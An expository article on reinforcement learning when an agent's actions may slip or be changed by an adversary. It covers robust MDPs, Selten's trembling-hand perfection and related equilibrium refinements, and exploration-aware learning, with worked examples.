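# Reinforcement learning when an adversary can change the agent's actions: trembling-hand and mixed-policy models

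## Decisions, worst cases and games: what the models are built from

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Researchers usually assume that the action the agent picks is the one that happens, but with robots this is often false. When a walking robot tells its leg to step forward, the leg usually does, but sometimes a gear sticks or somebody bumps into the robot, and the leg goes sideways instead. That hardly matters on an open floor, but at the top of a staircase it could make the robot fall. The problem is how an agent should choose an action when a different one may happen.

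The standard theory already covers deviations that are random with known probabilities. The harder case is when nobody knows the probabilities, or when something interferes on purpose. A cautious designer can then assume that an adversary picks the most harmful deviations, within some limit on how often or how far it can interfere. The adversary may be real, such as an attacker on the control channel, or just a way to reason about the worst case. Either way, a policy that earns a certain reward against the worst interference earns at least that much against any other interference within the same limit, but it may give up reward when nothing goes wrong.

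In game theory, Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand" describes a player who occasionally makes a move by mistake. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proposed two models for robot control. In one, an adversary takes over with a fixed probability, which resembles a sudden push. In the other, the adversary shifts every continuous action a little, which resembles the robot's body being heavier than expected. All of these are built from a few standard objects in decision theory and game theory.

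### Choosing without an opponent

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It has states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$, and rewards $r(s,a)$. It also has either a horizon (a fixed number of steps) or a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

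A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and mixed if it randomises. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run, and the agent tries to make its expected value as large as possible:

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ onwards. The Q-value is the expected return from taking action $a$ now, whatever the policy would have done, and following the policy afterwards:

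$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the value of the best action in it, given that the agent also acts well later:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

With a finite horizon, one solves this by backward induction, working from the last step back to the first. With discounting there is no last step, so one starts from any guess for $V$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the guesses converge to the only solution.

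*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the equation to a corridor with left, middle and right cells, where steps can fail. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right cell gives a reward of 1, with no rewards after that, and the discount factor is 0.9. From the middle cell, stepping right gives $V = 0.8 + 0.2\cdot 0.9\,V$, so $V \approx 0.976$. The same calculation for the left cell gives about 0.857. If steps always succeeded, the middle and left cells would have values of 1 and 0.9. Failures lower both values but require no new theory, because the transition probabilities can include any failure with known odds.

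Every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, because the value of mixing actions in a state is a weighted average of their Q-values, which can't exceed the largest of them. Deterministic policies are also convenient. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a randomised treatment rule would be hard to explain to doctors, since it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. The averaging argument can fail, though, when there is an adversary.

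### Choosing against an opponent

Matching pennies is the smallest game in which it does fail. The agent and the adversary each lay down a coin at the same moment. The agent wins 1 from the adversary if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in deterministic policies. If both players show heads, the adversary does better by switching to tails. The agent then does better by switching to tails too, and the switching continues through all four combinations and back to the start. Garrido-Merchán warns that a learning algorithm that can represent only deterministic policies will cycle this way for as long as it trains, and that a flat learning curve may hide the cycling.

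Suppose the agent shows heads with probability $x$. Its expected payoff is $2x-1$ if the adversary shows heads and $1-2x$ if the adversary shows tails. An adversary that knows $x$ picks the side that gives the agent less, so the agent does best at $x=\tfrac12$, where its expected payoff is 0 whichever side the adversary shows. By the same calculation, the adversary's best policy is also an even mixture.

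Behind this lies the question of who has to commit first. Write $v(\pi,\bar\pi)$ for the agent's expected return when it follows $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\bar\pi$. The max-min value is what the agent can guarantee if it commits first and the adversary replies. The min-max value is what the agent gets if the adversary commits first. Replying is never a disadvantage, so

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi} v(\pi,\bar\pi)\;\le\;\min_{\bar\pi}\max_{\pi} v(\pi,\bar\pi).$$

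Strong duality means that the two sides are equal, so it does not matter who commits first. In matching pennies with only deterministic policies, the left side is −1 and the right side is +1, which is the largest gap the payoffs allow. With mixed policies, both sides are 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that allowing mixed policies makes the two sides equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

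If a zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium, strong duality holds. Suppose each of two policies is a best reply to the other, and the agent earns $w$ when they meet. The agent can guarantee itself $w$ by committing to its policy, so the max-min value is at least $w$. The adversary can hold the agent to $w$ by committing to its own policy, so the min-max value is at most $w$. The max-min value can't exceed the min-max value, so both equal $w$. Every equilibrium of the game therefore gives the agent the same return, which is called the value of the game. Grand-Clément also proves the converse, that strong duality implies a Nash equilibrium, for an adversary that picks the transition probabilities of an MDP.

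A zero-sum Markov game extends all this to many steps. It is an MDP with two players who both influence the rewards and the transitions, one maximising and the other minimising the same return. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that the Bellman equation survives with one change: at each state, instead of taking a maximum over actions, one solves a small matrix game,

$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,\bar a)+\gamma V^*(s')\big],$$

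where $\bar a$ is the adversary's action, and $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$ here are the two players' mixtures in state $s$. Repeated application still converges at rate $\gamma$, and both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state, though they may have to be mixed.

The value of such a game is the expected return the agent can guarantee whatever the adversary does, which can differ from its return against a particular adversary. Garrido-Merchán works through a game that alternates between two states, with matching pennies in one and a matrix game worth 1 to the agent in the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value from the matching-pennies state is about 4.74. Yet under one pair of fixed policies the agent earns 6.71 from the same state, because that adversary plays badly. A robustness test therefore needs an adversary that responds as well as it can to the policy,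 since the policy's return against the adversary it trained with may overstate its robustness.

### When the model itself is uncertain

A robust MDP puts the adversary somewhere else. The designer does not know the transition probabilities exactly (or, in some versions, the rewards), only that they lie in some set $\mathcal{P}$, the uncertainty set. The agent looks for the policy with the best return under the worst member of the set:

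$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

Planning for the worst case can change which action an agent chooses. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a good outcome is worth 10 and a bad one 0. One action reaches the good outcome with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, the other with probability exactly 0.7. An agent that plans with the midpoint, 0.75, expects 7.5 from the uncertain action and takes it. A robust agent plans with the lowest probability, 0.6, so it expects only 6 from that action and takes the other, which has an expected value of 7.

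The problem is difficult for arbitrary uncertainty sets. Grand-Clément gives a case in which one unknown number $p$ governs the moves out of two different states. The adversary would prefer $p=1$ if the agent starts in the first state and $p=0$ if it starts in the second, but $p$ must have the same value in both cases. An agent that is equally likely to start in either state can exploit this conflict by randomising, while an agent that certainly starts in the second state should not randomise at all, so no single policy is best from every start. Even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

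The usual remedy is to assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that $\mathcal{P}$ is a product $\prod_s \mathcal{P}_s$ and the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in another. The agent's policies already have this form, since its choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. For a fixed agent policy, the adversary therefore faces its own MDP, in which the "actions" are the transition probabilities in $\mathcal{P}_s$, and a Bellman equation gives the worst case state by state. Grand-Clément shows that if the sets are also closed and convex, strong duality holds and the agent needs no memory of earlier states.

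A deterministic policy is enough if the adversary sees the agent's action before picking the transition, because randomising would hide nothing. If the adversary must pick before seeing the action, the agent may need a mixed policy, as in matching pennies. Garrido-Merchán notes that when the adversary is a trained neural network, the need to randomise can depend on whether the network receives the agent's action as an input.

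Rectangularity is a restrictive assumption. A robot's unknown weight is the same in every state, so the uncertainty set it generates is not rectangular. Treating that set as rectangular lets the imagined adversary change the robot's weight from one step to the next, which makes the model too pessimistic. Unreliable actions fit the assumption much better, because a motor can misfire differently in different states. Tessler and colleagues show that their model of an adversary who takes over with a fixed probability is a robust MDP with a rectangular set.

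### A problem with two routes

A problem small enough to solve by hand is useful for comparing assumptions about slips. A slip occurs when the action carried out is not the one the agent chose. In this problem, an agent must get past an obstacle by taking either a narrow ledge or a longer detour. It first chooses a route, then chooses how to move along it.

| Where the agent is | Action | What follows |
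|---|---|---|
| Start | ledge | no reward; the agent is on the ledge |
| Start | detour | no reward; the agent is on the detour |
| Ledge | forward | reward 10; end |
| Ledge | sideways | reward −100; end |
| Detour | forward | reward 8; end |
| Detour | sideways | reward 6; end |

There is no discounting, and the agent can slip at both steps. Each state has only two actions, so a slip always replaces the chosen action with the other one. An agent that chose the detour may end up on the ledge, and an agent that chose "forward" may go sideways.

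Without slips, the problem is easy to solve by backward induction. The better second action is "forward" on both routes, worth 10 on the ledge and 8 on the detour. The Q-values at the start are therefore 10 for "ledge" and 8 for "detour", so the agent takes the ledge and the value of the problem is 10. The ledge yields 2 more than the detour if the second step goes right, but 106 less if it goes wrong.

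The policy "take the ledge, go forward there, but go sideways on the detour" also earns 10. Going sideways on the detour is plainly a bad choice, but it doesn't reduce the reward because the agent never reaches the detour. Grand-Clément makes the general point that a policy that is optimal from one particular start need not act sensibly in states it never visits. Once a slip at the start can put the agent on the detour, the bad choice there can reduce its reward.

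## Selten's trembling hand: equilibria that survive small mistakes

In a game, a foolish plan for a state that is never reached can even help a player, because it can serve as a threat. Van Damme (2002) gives an example in *Strategic Equilibrium*. A newcomer decides whether to enter a market, and if it enters, the owner of a chain store either accepts the competition or fights it. Each cell lists the newcomer's payoff first and the owner's second.

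| | Owner accepts | Owner fights |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Newcomer enters | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer enters and the owner accepts. In another, the newcomer stays out because the owner plans to fight if it enters. The newcomer gets 1 by staying out and would get 0 by entering, and the plan doesn't lower the owner's payoff because nobody enters. But the threat isn't credible, because once the newcomer is in the market, the owner gets 1 by accepting and 0 by fighting.

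Selten's first remedy, in 1965, was to require an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every later part of the game that is a complete game by itself. The owner's decision after entry is a subgame, and fighting is a mistake there, so the requirement rules out the threat to fight. The remedy fails if the owner has to decide before learning whether the newcomer has entered. The payoffs are the same, but the owner's decision no longer starts a subgame, so the requirement no longer rules out the threat.

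Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, acknowledged that the earlier definition left problems in the unreached parts of a game, and proposed a stricter one. The new definition supposes that every player occasionally makes a mistake, so no part of the game is left unreached. If the newcomer enters by accident once in a hundred times, a plan to fight lowers the owner's average payoff by 0.01, whether or not the owner sees the entry.

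### Slips that shrink to nothing

In Selten's model, a player at decision point $h$ suffers a moment of insanity with a small probability $\alpha_h$. Its action then comes from some unexplained distribution $\sigma_h$ that gives every action a positive probability. If its nominal policy is $\pi$, its actual behaviour is

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid h)=(1-\alpha_h)\,\pi(a\mid h)+\alpha_h\,\sigma_h(a).$$

The probability of a slip does not depend on the intended action, and slips at different decision points are independent. The original game with these slips added is called the perturbed game. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's nominal policy is the best available, given that every player slips.

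A perfect equilibrium is a limit of such equilibria as the slip probabilities go to zero. Every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has at least one perfect equilibrium. Each perturbed game has an equilibrium, and the set of policies is closed and bounded, so some sequence of these equilibria converges.

An equivalent test is easier to apply. A combination of policies is perfect if some sequence of combinations converges to it, with every combination in the sequence giving every action a positive probability, and each player's policy in the perfect combination is a best reply to every member of the sequence. Van Damme stresses that one such sequence is enough, so the equilibrium doesn't have to withstand every pattern of slips.

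The assumption that mistakes are independent is strong, because a player who has just watched an opponent blunder must still expect the opponent to act sensibly at its next move. Van Damme reports game theorist Ken Binmore's objection that people depart from perfect rationality in systematic ways. Machines also fail in systematic ways, since a motor that has jammed once may well jam again.

Perfection also doesn't make a lone agent cautious, because it depends only on the limit as the slip probability approaches zero. In the problem with two routes, it rules out the plan to go sideways on the detour, but the agent still takes the ledge. With a slip probability of 0.05 at the second step, going forward is worth 4.5 on the ledge and 7.9 on the detour, so the detour is better. As the probability shrinks, those values approach 10 and 8, so the ledge becomes better.

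### A game with one survivor

Garrido-Merchán applies the test to a game in which both players receive the same payoff. One chooses the row and the other the column.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four combinations, (a,c), (b,c) and (b,d), are Nash equilibria, and all three have a payoff of 1. Suppose the players intend (a,c), but the column player slips to d with probability $\alpha$. The row player then gets $1-\alpha$ from a and 1 from b. Since b is better for every positive $\alpha$, however small, no sequence of slips can support (a,c). The same argument eliminates (b,d), because the column player does better with c if the row player sometimes slips to a. Only (b,c) survives, because b gives 1 whatever the column player does, and c gives 1 whatever the row player does.

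The problem with a is that it is weakly dominated, meaning b is never worse and sometimes better. Van Damme showed that in two-player games with simultaneous moves, the perfect equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated policy. With more players, an equilibrium can avoid weakly dominated policies and still not be perfect.

### Whose mistakes a player reckons with

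A player that moves more than once may also slip at its own later moves. Selten's definition accounts for these slips by treating each decision point as a separate agent with the same payoffs as the player it belongs to. Each agent allows for slips by all the others. This version is called extensive-form perfect equilibrium, after the game tree, or "extensive form", that lists the moves in order.

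Van Damme describes a game in which allowing for small mistakes can, oddly, lead a player to give up a guaranteed payoff. Player 1 can make a simple choice itself or hand it to player 2, and gets 1 if whoever decides chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. Without mistakes, player 1 could guarantee itself 1 by keeping the choice. But if player 1 expects to slip with probability 0.02 and expects player 2 to slip with probability 0.01, keeping the choice is worth 0.98 and handing it over is worth 0.99. Handing it over can therefore be part of a perfect equilibrium.

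In van Damme's alternative, quasi-perfect equilibrium, a player allows for others' mistakes but assumes it will make none itself from now on. Player 1 then compares 0.99 with 1 and keeps the choice. The game theorist Jean-François Mertens thought this concept far superior to the original.

Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, object to quasi-perfection with a one-player example. The player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or move on to a second choice between 1 and 0. Quasi-perfection allows moving on, since the player is sure of choosing correctly later. Extensive-form perfection requires taking the 1 immediately, which is the sensible choice if mistakes are possible at all. The objection matters a great deal for a robot acting alone, because it has no opponents and quasi-perfection would therefore ignore every mistake it could make.

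Some games have no equilibrium that satisfies both definitions. In a game devised by Mertens, two players vote secretly on which of them will do an easy task, and both earn 1 if it is done correctly and 0 if it isn't. If each votes for itself, one of them is chosen at random. If each votes for the other, an outsider does the task and never fails. A player that takes its own future slips into account, and thinks it is at least as likely to slip as the other player, should vote for the other. Selten's definition gives both players the same beliefs about slips, so at least one of them will vote for the other, whereas under quasi-perfection both vote for themselves.

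Blume and Meier propose a compromise in which a player allows for its own future slips but considers them infinitely less likely than anyone else's. They let the player's own expected slips go to zero first, then the others' slips. With this change, player 1 keeps the choice in van Damme's game, and the lone player takes its payoff of 1 immediately.

These disagreements depend on ties. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, complete a proof that extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria coincide in generic games, roughly those whose payoffs have no special coincidences. But that result is about slips whose probability approaches zero. If the probability stays fixed, an agent's best policy can depend on whether it accounts for its own slips, even without ties.

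### When costly mistakes are rarer

Selten's definition lets a player make terrible mistakes as often as mild ones, or more often, and this can bring back an empty threat. Suppose the newcomer can also botch its entry, which gives it −1 whatever the owner does. The owner gets 1 by accepting a botched entry and 5 by fighting it. Botching is always worse for the newcomer than staying out, so it ought to be irrelevant. But if the newcomer makes ordinary and botched entries by mistake equally often, fighting earns the owner an average of 2.5 after a mistake, while accepting earns only 1. Planning to fight is now a best reply, so there is a perfect equilibrium in which the owner plans to fight and the newcomer stays out.

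Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, introduced proper equilibrium to deal with cases like this. Every action must again have positive probability, but whenever action $a$ would earn a player less than action $b$ against the others' current policies,

$$\pi(a)\le\delta\,\pi(b).$$

A proper equilibrium is a limit of such policies as $\delta$ goes to zero. If the owner plans to fight, an ordinary entry earns the newcomer about 0 and a botched one −1, so botched entries must be much rarer than ordinary ones. For $\delta$ below 1/4, the owner then does better by accepting, which rules out the threat to fight. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, and every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium.

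Properness can also rule out perfect equilibria in zero-sum games. Suppose one player hides a coin heads up or tails up, and the other can win it either by guessing correctly or by grabbing it. Grabbing always works, and every way of hiding the coin is perfect, but only an even mixture of heads and tails is proper. If the hider favoured heads, guessing tails would be a worse mistake than guessing heads and so much rarer, and the hider would do better by switching to tails. Van Damme notes that properness leaves essentially one equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, in which players cautiously exploit their opponent's mistakes.

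### Whether an ε-greedy learner finds a perfect equilibrium

An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value, but with probability ε it picks one uniformly at random to explore. Garrido-Merchán says such a learner implicitly targets trembling-hand perfection. This is right for the two-by-two game, where any exploration by the column player makes b better than a, but it is wrong in general, mainly because exploration often continues at a fixed rate.

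If the payoff of (a,c) in that game rises from 1 to 1.005, a becomes the better reply to c whenever slips are rarer than about 1 in 200, so (a,c) is the only perfect equilibrium. But if each player slips to its other action with probability 0.01, the row player earns about 0.995 from a against an opponent who intends c, and still earns 1 from b. The only equilibrium with those slips is (b,c). A learner that explores at this rate should therefore not end up at the perfect equilibrium.

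In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm, for learners with a fixed exploration rate ε, converges with high probability to an "ε-greedy Nash equilibrium", in which no player can gain by switching to another ε-greedy policy. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, ε and the discount factor together determine whether cooperation and defection are both equilibria or only one of them is. *Decoding trust* (2023) treats the exploration that remains after training as trembling hands, and finds in simulation that trust between two learners falls steadily as ε rises.

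The convergence proof also requires the game to be weakly acyclic, meaning that from any starting point, some sequence of best replies, made by one player at a time, leads to an equilibrium. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic. In its perfect equilibrium, each player plays heads and tails with equal probability. An ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 can't represent this, because the policy plays one side 95% of the time.

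Letting ε shrink to zero brings a learner closer to Selten's definition, but ε has to shrink slowly enough. Suppose the column player in the original two-by-two game intends c and slips to d in round $n$ with probability $1/n^2$, starting from the second round. The probability that it never slips is one half, and in that case the row player never finds out what is wrong with a. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) gives a method that controls the rate. The method solves a sequence of games with smaller and smaller slip probabilities, adding to each a penalty term that makes it easier to solve. The solutions converge to an extensive-form perfect equilibrium if the penalty's weight falls faster than a sufficiently high power of the slip probability.

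Even then, uniform exploration is only one of the patterns of mistakes that Selten allows. If fighting a botched entry earned the owner 1.5 instead of 5, the threat would be worthwhile only if botched entries were more than twice as common as ordinary ones. Selten's definition accepts the threat because some sequence of slips supports it, even though uniform slips do not. John Harsanyi and Selten later called equilibria based on equally likely mistakes "uniformly perfect", and these more closely match an ε-greedy learner whose exploration gradually falls to zero.

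Garrido-Merchán similarly claims that Boltzmann exploration targets proper equilibrium, because it makes mistakes rarer when they lose more payoff. It picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls the randomness. But it can miss even a perfect equilibrium. Suppose the row player's payoffs are the same as in the original two-by-two game, but the column player gets 1 for c and 0 for d whatever the row player does. Again only (b,c) is perfect. At $\tau=0.1$ the column player picks d with probability 0.000045, so b is better than a by just 0.000045. This is negligible next to the temperature, so the row player picks a 49.99% of the time. Lowering the temperature brings this even closer to 50%, because the column player's mistakes disappear much faster than the temperature falls.

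Lee, Rengarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games with Strategic Complementarities*, call their equilibrium "trembling-hand-perfect" although its slip probability stays fixed. They study mean field games, which have so many players that each responds only to the overall distribution of the others. The players in their model know they will keep slipping, so they choose the policy that is best with the slips included. *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Mean Field Games* (2026) instead keeps Selten's limit for games of this kind and proves that an equilibrium exists.

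## Random slips: learning a policy that allows for its own exploration noise

Even without an opponent, an agent that explores at a fixed rate set by its designer makes random slips that can change which policy is best. The standard example is cliff walking, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff between them along the bottom edge. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start.

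In the textbook's section *Q-learning*, Sutton and Barto compare two learning algorithms on this grid, both ε-greedy with ε = 0.1. Each keeps a table of Q-values. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it shifts $Q(s,a)$ a little way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

In Q-learning's target, $a'$ is the best next action according to the table, while in SARSA's (short for state, action, reward, state, action) it is the action the agent actually takes next, exploratory or not.

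Q-learning learns the path right along the edge, which is the shortest and would be optimal for an agent that never slipped. When it slips, this agent picks among four directions, so it steps off the edge with probability 0.025 at each square, or about 22% over ten squares. SARSA learns a longer path further from the cliff and earns more during training. If ε gradually shrinks to zero, both algorithms end up on the edge.

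### The best policy for an agent that keeps slipping

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, define what a slipping agent should aim for. Fix a slip probability $\alpha$ and a policy $\pi_0$ that takes over whenever the agent slips. As in Selten's model, an agent with nominal policy $\pi$ then follows the mixture $(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha\pi_0$, but here $\alpha$ does not shrink to zero. The α-optimal policy is the nominal policy whose mixture has the highest expected return:

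$$\pi^*_\alpha\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;R\big((1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha\pi_0\big).$$

If $\pi_0$ is uniform and $\alpha=\varepsilon$, this is the best nominal policy for an ε-greedy agent. (If an adversary chooses $\pi_0$, the same mixture becomes the first of the two robust models of Tessler and colleagues.)

To find this policy, one moves the slips out of the agent and into the environment. The result is a surrogate MDP, with the same states and actions but with rewards and transitions

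$$r_\alpha(s,a)=\alpha\sum_b\pi_0(b\mid s)\,r(s,b)+(1-\alpha)\,r(s,a),$$
$$P_\alpha(s'\mid s,a)=\alpha\sum_b\pi_0(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,b)+(1-\alpha)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where the sums average over the actions $b$ that $\pi_0$ might pick in $s$. A policy that never slips in the surrogate MDP has exactly the same expected return as its slipping version in the original. So the α-optimal policy is simply an optimal policy of the surrogate MDP, and any ordinary MDP solver will find it. Its value satisfies

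$$V_\alpha(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q_\alpha(s,a)+\alpha\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,Q_\alpha(s,a),$$

where $Q_\alpha(s,a)$ is the Q-value of $a$ in the original MDP if $a$ itself is certain to happen but later actions may slip. The agent controls the first term, and the second is the same whatever it chooses. Randomising on purpose gains nothing here, because the surrogate is an ordinary MDP.

Sutton and Barto use the surrogate MDP for uniform slips in their chapter *Monte Carlo Methods*, although Shani and colleagues present the construction as new. Sutton and Barto use it to prove that repeatedly improving an ε-greedy policy leads to the best policy available to an agent that must keep exploring. The 2019 paper by Shani and colleagues allows any $\pi_0$ and works out the consequences.

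The two-route problem shows the effect on a choice. A uniform slip picks one of two actions at random, so half of all slips do no harm, and the wrong action happens with probability $\alpha/2$. An agent that intends to go forward can expect

$$\text{ledge: } 10\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)-100\cdot\frac{\alpha}{2}=10-55\alpha,$$
$$\text{detour: } 8\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)+6\cdot\frac{\alpha}{2}=8-\alpha.$$

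The two are equal at $\alpha=1/27$, or about 0.037. The agent should take the ledge if slips are rarer than this and the detour if they are more frequent. Slips at the start don't change this threshold, because their probability and consequences are the same whichever route the agent chose.

At $\alpha=0.1$ the wrong action happens one time in twenty, so the ledge is again worth 4.5 and the detour 7.9. When the agent can also slip at the start, choosing the detour earns 7.73 on average and choosing the ledge earns 4.67. Q-learning would converge to the slip-free values, 10 for the ledge and 8 for the detour, so it would choose the ledge however often the agent fell off it.

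### Switching the slips off

Exploration is mostly useful in training, and designers usually reduce it or turn it off when they deploy the agent. Shani and colleagues prove that this doesn't lower the return of a policy built around slips. If the α-optimal policy slips with any smaller probability $\beta$ instead of $\alpha$, its expected return is at least as high from every state, and strictly higher from some state unless $\pi_0$ was already optimal.

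This is because the nominal action is always the best one according to $V_\alpha$, so it is at least as good as any action $\pi_0$ would choose. Replacing some slips with nominal actions therefore can't lower the return at any step, and the gains accumulate over later steps.

In the two-route problem with $\alpha=0.1$, turning off the slips raises the agent's return from 7.73 to 8. The agent could get 10 by taking the other route, but it still takes the detour, which lowers its return by 2 to protect against slips that no longer happen.

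Eliminating slips can also be worse than only reducing them. In a counterexample from Shani and colleagues, the agent chooses between a state worth 0.8 for certain and a second state where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. A slip in the first choice always sends the agent to the second state, and a slip there always picks the action that earns 0. (The totals below omit a discount factor common to all of them.) With a slip probability of $\alpha=0.25$, the second state is worth only 0.75, so the agent aims for the first and earns 0.7875 on average. The same policy earns 0.8 with no slips, but 0.81 with a slip probability of 0.1, because the second state is then worth 0.9 and slips sometimes take the agent there.

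### What slips cost, and whether they buy anything

If the agent will eventually stop slipping, why not learn the slip-free optimum from the beginning? Shani and colleagues answer with a bound on the agent's loss that involves two quantities. One is the cost of a single slip in state $s$, for an agent that acts optimally ever after:

$$L(s)=V^*(s)-\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a),\qquad L=\max_s L(s).$$

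On the ledge this is $10-(-45)=55$, and on the detour it is $8-7=1$. These are the numbers that multiplied $\alpha$ in the values of the two routes. The other quantity, $\delta$, is the largest error in the agent's estimate of $V_\alpha$ over all states. If the agent acts greedily on that estimate and keeps slipping, then compared with an optimal agent that never slips it loses at most

$$\frac{\alpha L}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2(1-\alpha)\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

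The first term is the bias, meaning the loss caused by slips. Each step adds an expected loss of at most $\alpha L$, and summing the discounted losses gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The second term is the sensitivity to estimation errors. A wrong estimate can make one action look too good by $\gamma\delta$ and another too bad by $\gamma\delta$, but this matters only when the agent's own choice takes effect, which has probability $1-\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rises, the bias grows and the sensitivity falls.

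This argument for learning with slips is weaker than it may look. For a given $\delta$, the bound is linear in $\alpha$ and decreases only if $2\gamma\delta>L$, meaning that the estimates are so poor that errors could do more harm than the worst slip. In that case the bound is lowest at $\alpha=1$, where the agent ignores what it has learned and follows $\pi_0$. The bound supports a moderate slip probability only if $\delta$ is smaller for the slip-aware values, meaning that they are easier to learn. That is plausible, since an agent that keeps falling off a cliff sees little of what lies beyond it, but Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved it.

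The bias is easier to control. If the slip probability varies between states, the bias depends on the largest value of $\alpha(s)L(s)$, so a designer who knows where slips do the most harm can reduce exploration there. Suppose the agent in the two-route problem explores at a rate of 0.1 everywhere except on the ledge, where the rate is 0.03. The ledge is then worth 8.35 and the detour 7.9, so the agent takes the ledge.

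Shani and colleagues tried this in a maze with a cliff and a narrow passage between its two halves. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling off the cliff. The agent needs a lot of exploration to find the passage, but with a slip probability of 0.3 the α-optimal policy is to stay in the left half and never try for the goal. Lowering the probability to 0.1 in the passage and the two squares around it improved the slip-aware learners but not Q-learning, whose target doesn't account for exploration.

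### The action chosen and the action taken

After each step, an agent whose actions sometimes slip has access to both the action it chose and the action that was executed, and it can credit the result to either one. Shani and colleagues develop an algorithm for each option.

Their "Expected" algorithm credits the action that happened. It works like Q-learning, but the target allows for the next slip:

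$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\alpha)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\alpha\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')\Big].$$

This algorithm has been traced back to John (1994), *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, among others. SARSA estimates the same average by sampling, since over many visits its next action is exploratory about as often as in the formula.

The "Surrogate" algorithm updates the value of the action the agent chose, even if a slip replaced it, and so treats slips as randomness in the environment. Its Q-values differ from the Expected values but rank the actions in the same order. At the start of the two-route problem with $\alpha=0.1$, the Expected values are 4.5 for the ledge and 7.9 for the detour, while the Surrogate values are 4.67 and 7.73. The gap between the two routes is $1-\alpha$ times as large under Surrogate, because a choice only matters if no slip overrides it.

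In a simple version of the Surrogate algorithm, an agent that keeps choosing the same action never records a result for the others, even when a slip carries one of them out. Shani and colleagues fix this by keeping both a Surrogate table and an Expected table. When the agent slips, it updates the Surrogate values of all actions, because the result would have been the same whichever it had chosen. When it doesn't slip, it updates the chosen action's Surrogate value from the result and the other actions' values from the Expected table. Both tables converge to the correct values with probability 1, provided that every action keeps happening in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

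### Gaussian noise is different

A robot's action is often continuous, such as the torque on a joint, and the usual way to explore is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to it at every step. Averaging the rewards and transitions over the noise around the intended action again gives a surrogate MDP that an ordinary solver can solve. But the guarantee about switching off the slips no longer holds.

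Shani and colleagues show this with a single state and a reward that has two equal peaks, near $u=-1$ and $u=1$:

$$r(u)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\Big(e^{-(u-1)^2}+e^{-(u+1)^2}\Big).$$

With $\sigma=1$, the best intended action is $u=0$, halfway between the peaks, because noise in either direction moves the agent towards one of them. Its expected reward is about 0.23. If the designer switches off the noise, the agent always takes $u=0$, in the dip between the peaks, and earns about 0.21. It would earn about 0.29 by aiming at either peak.

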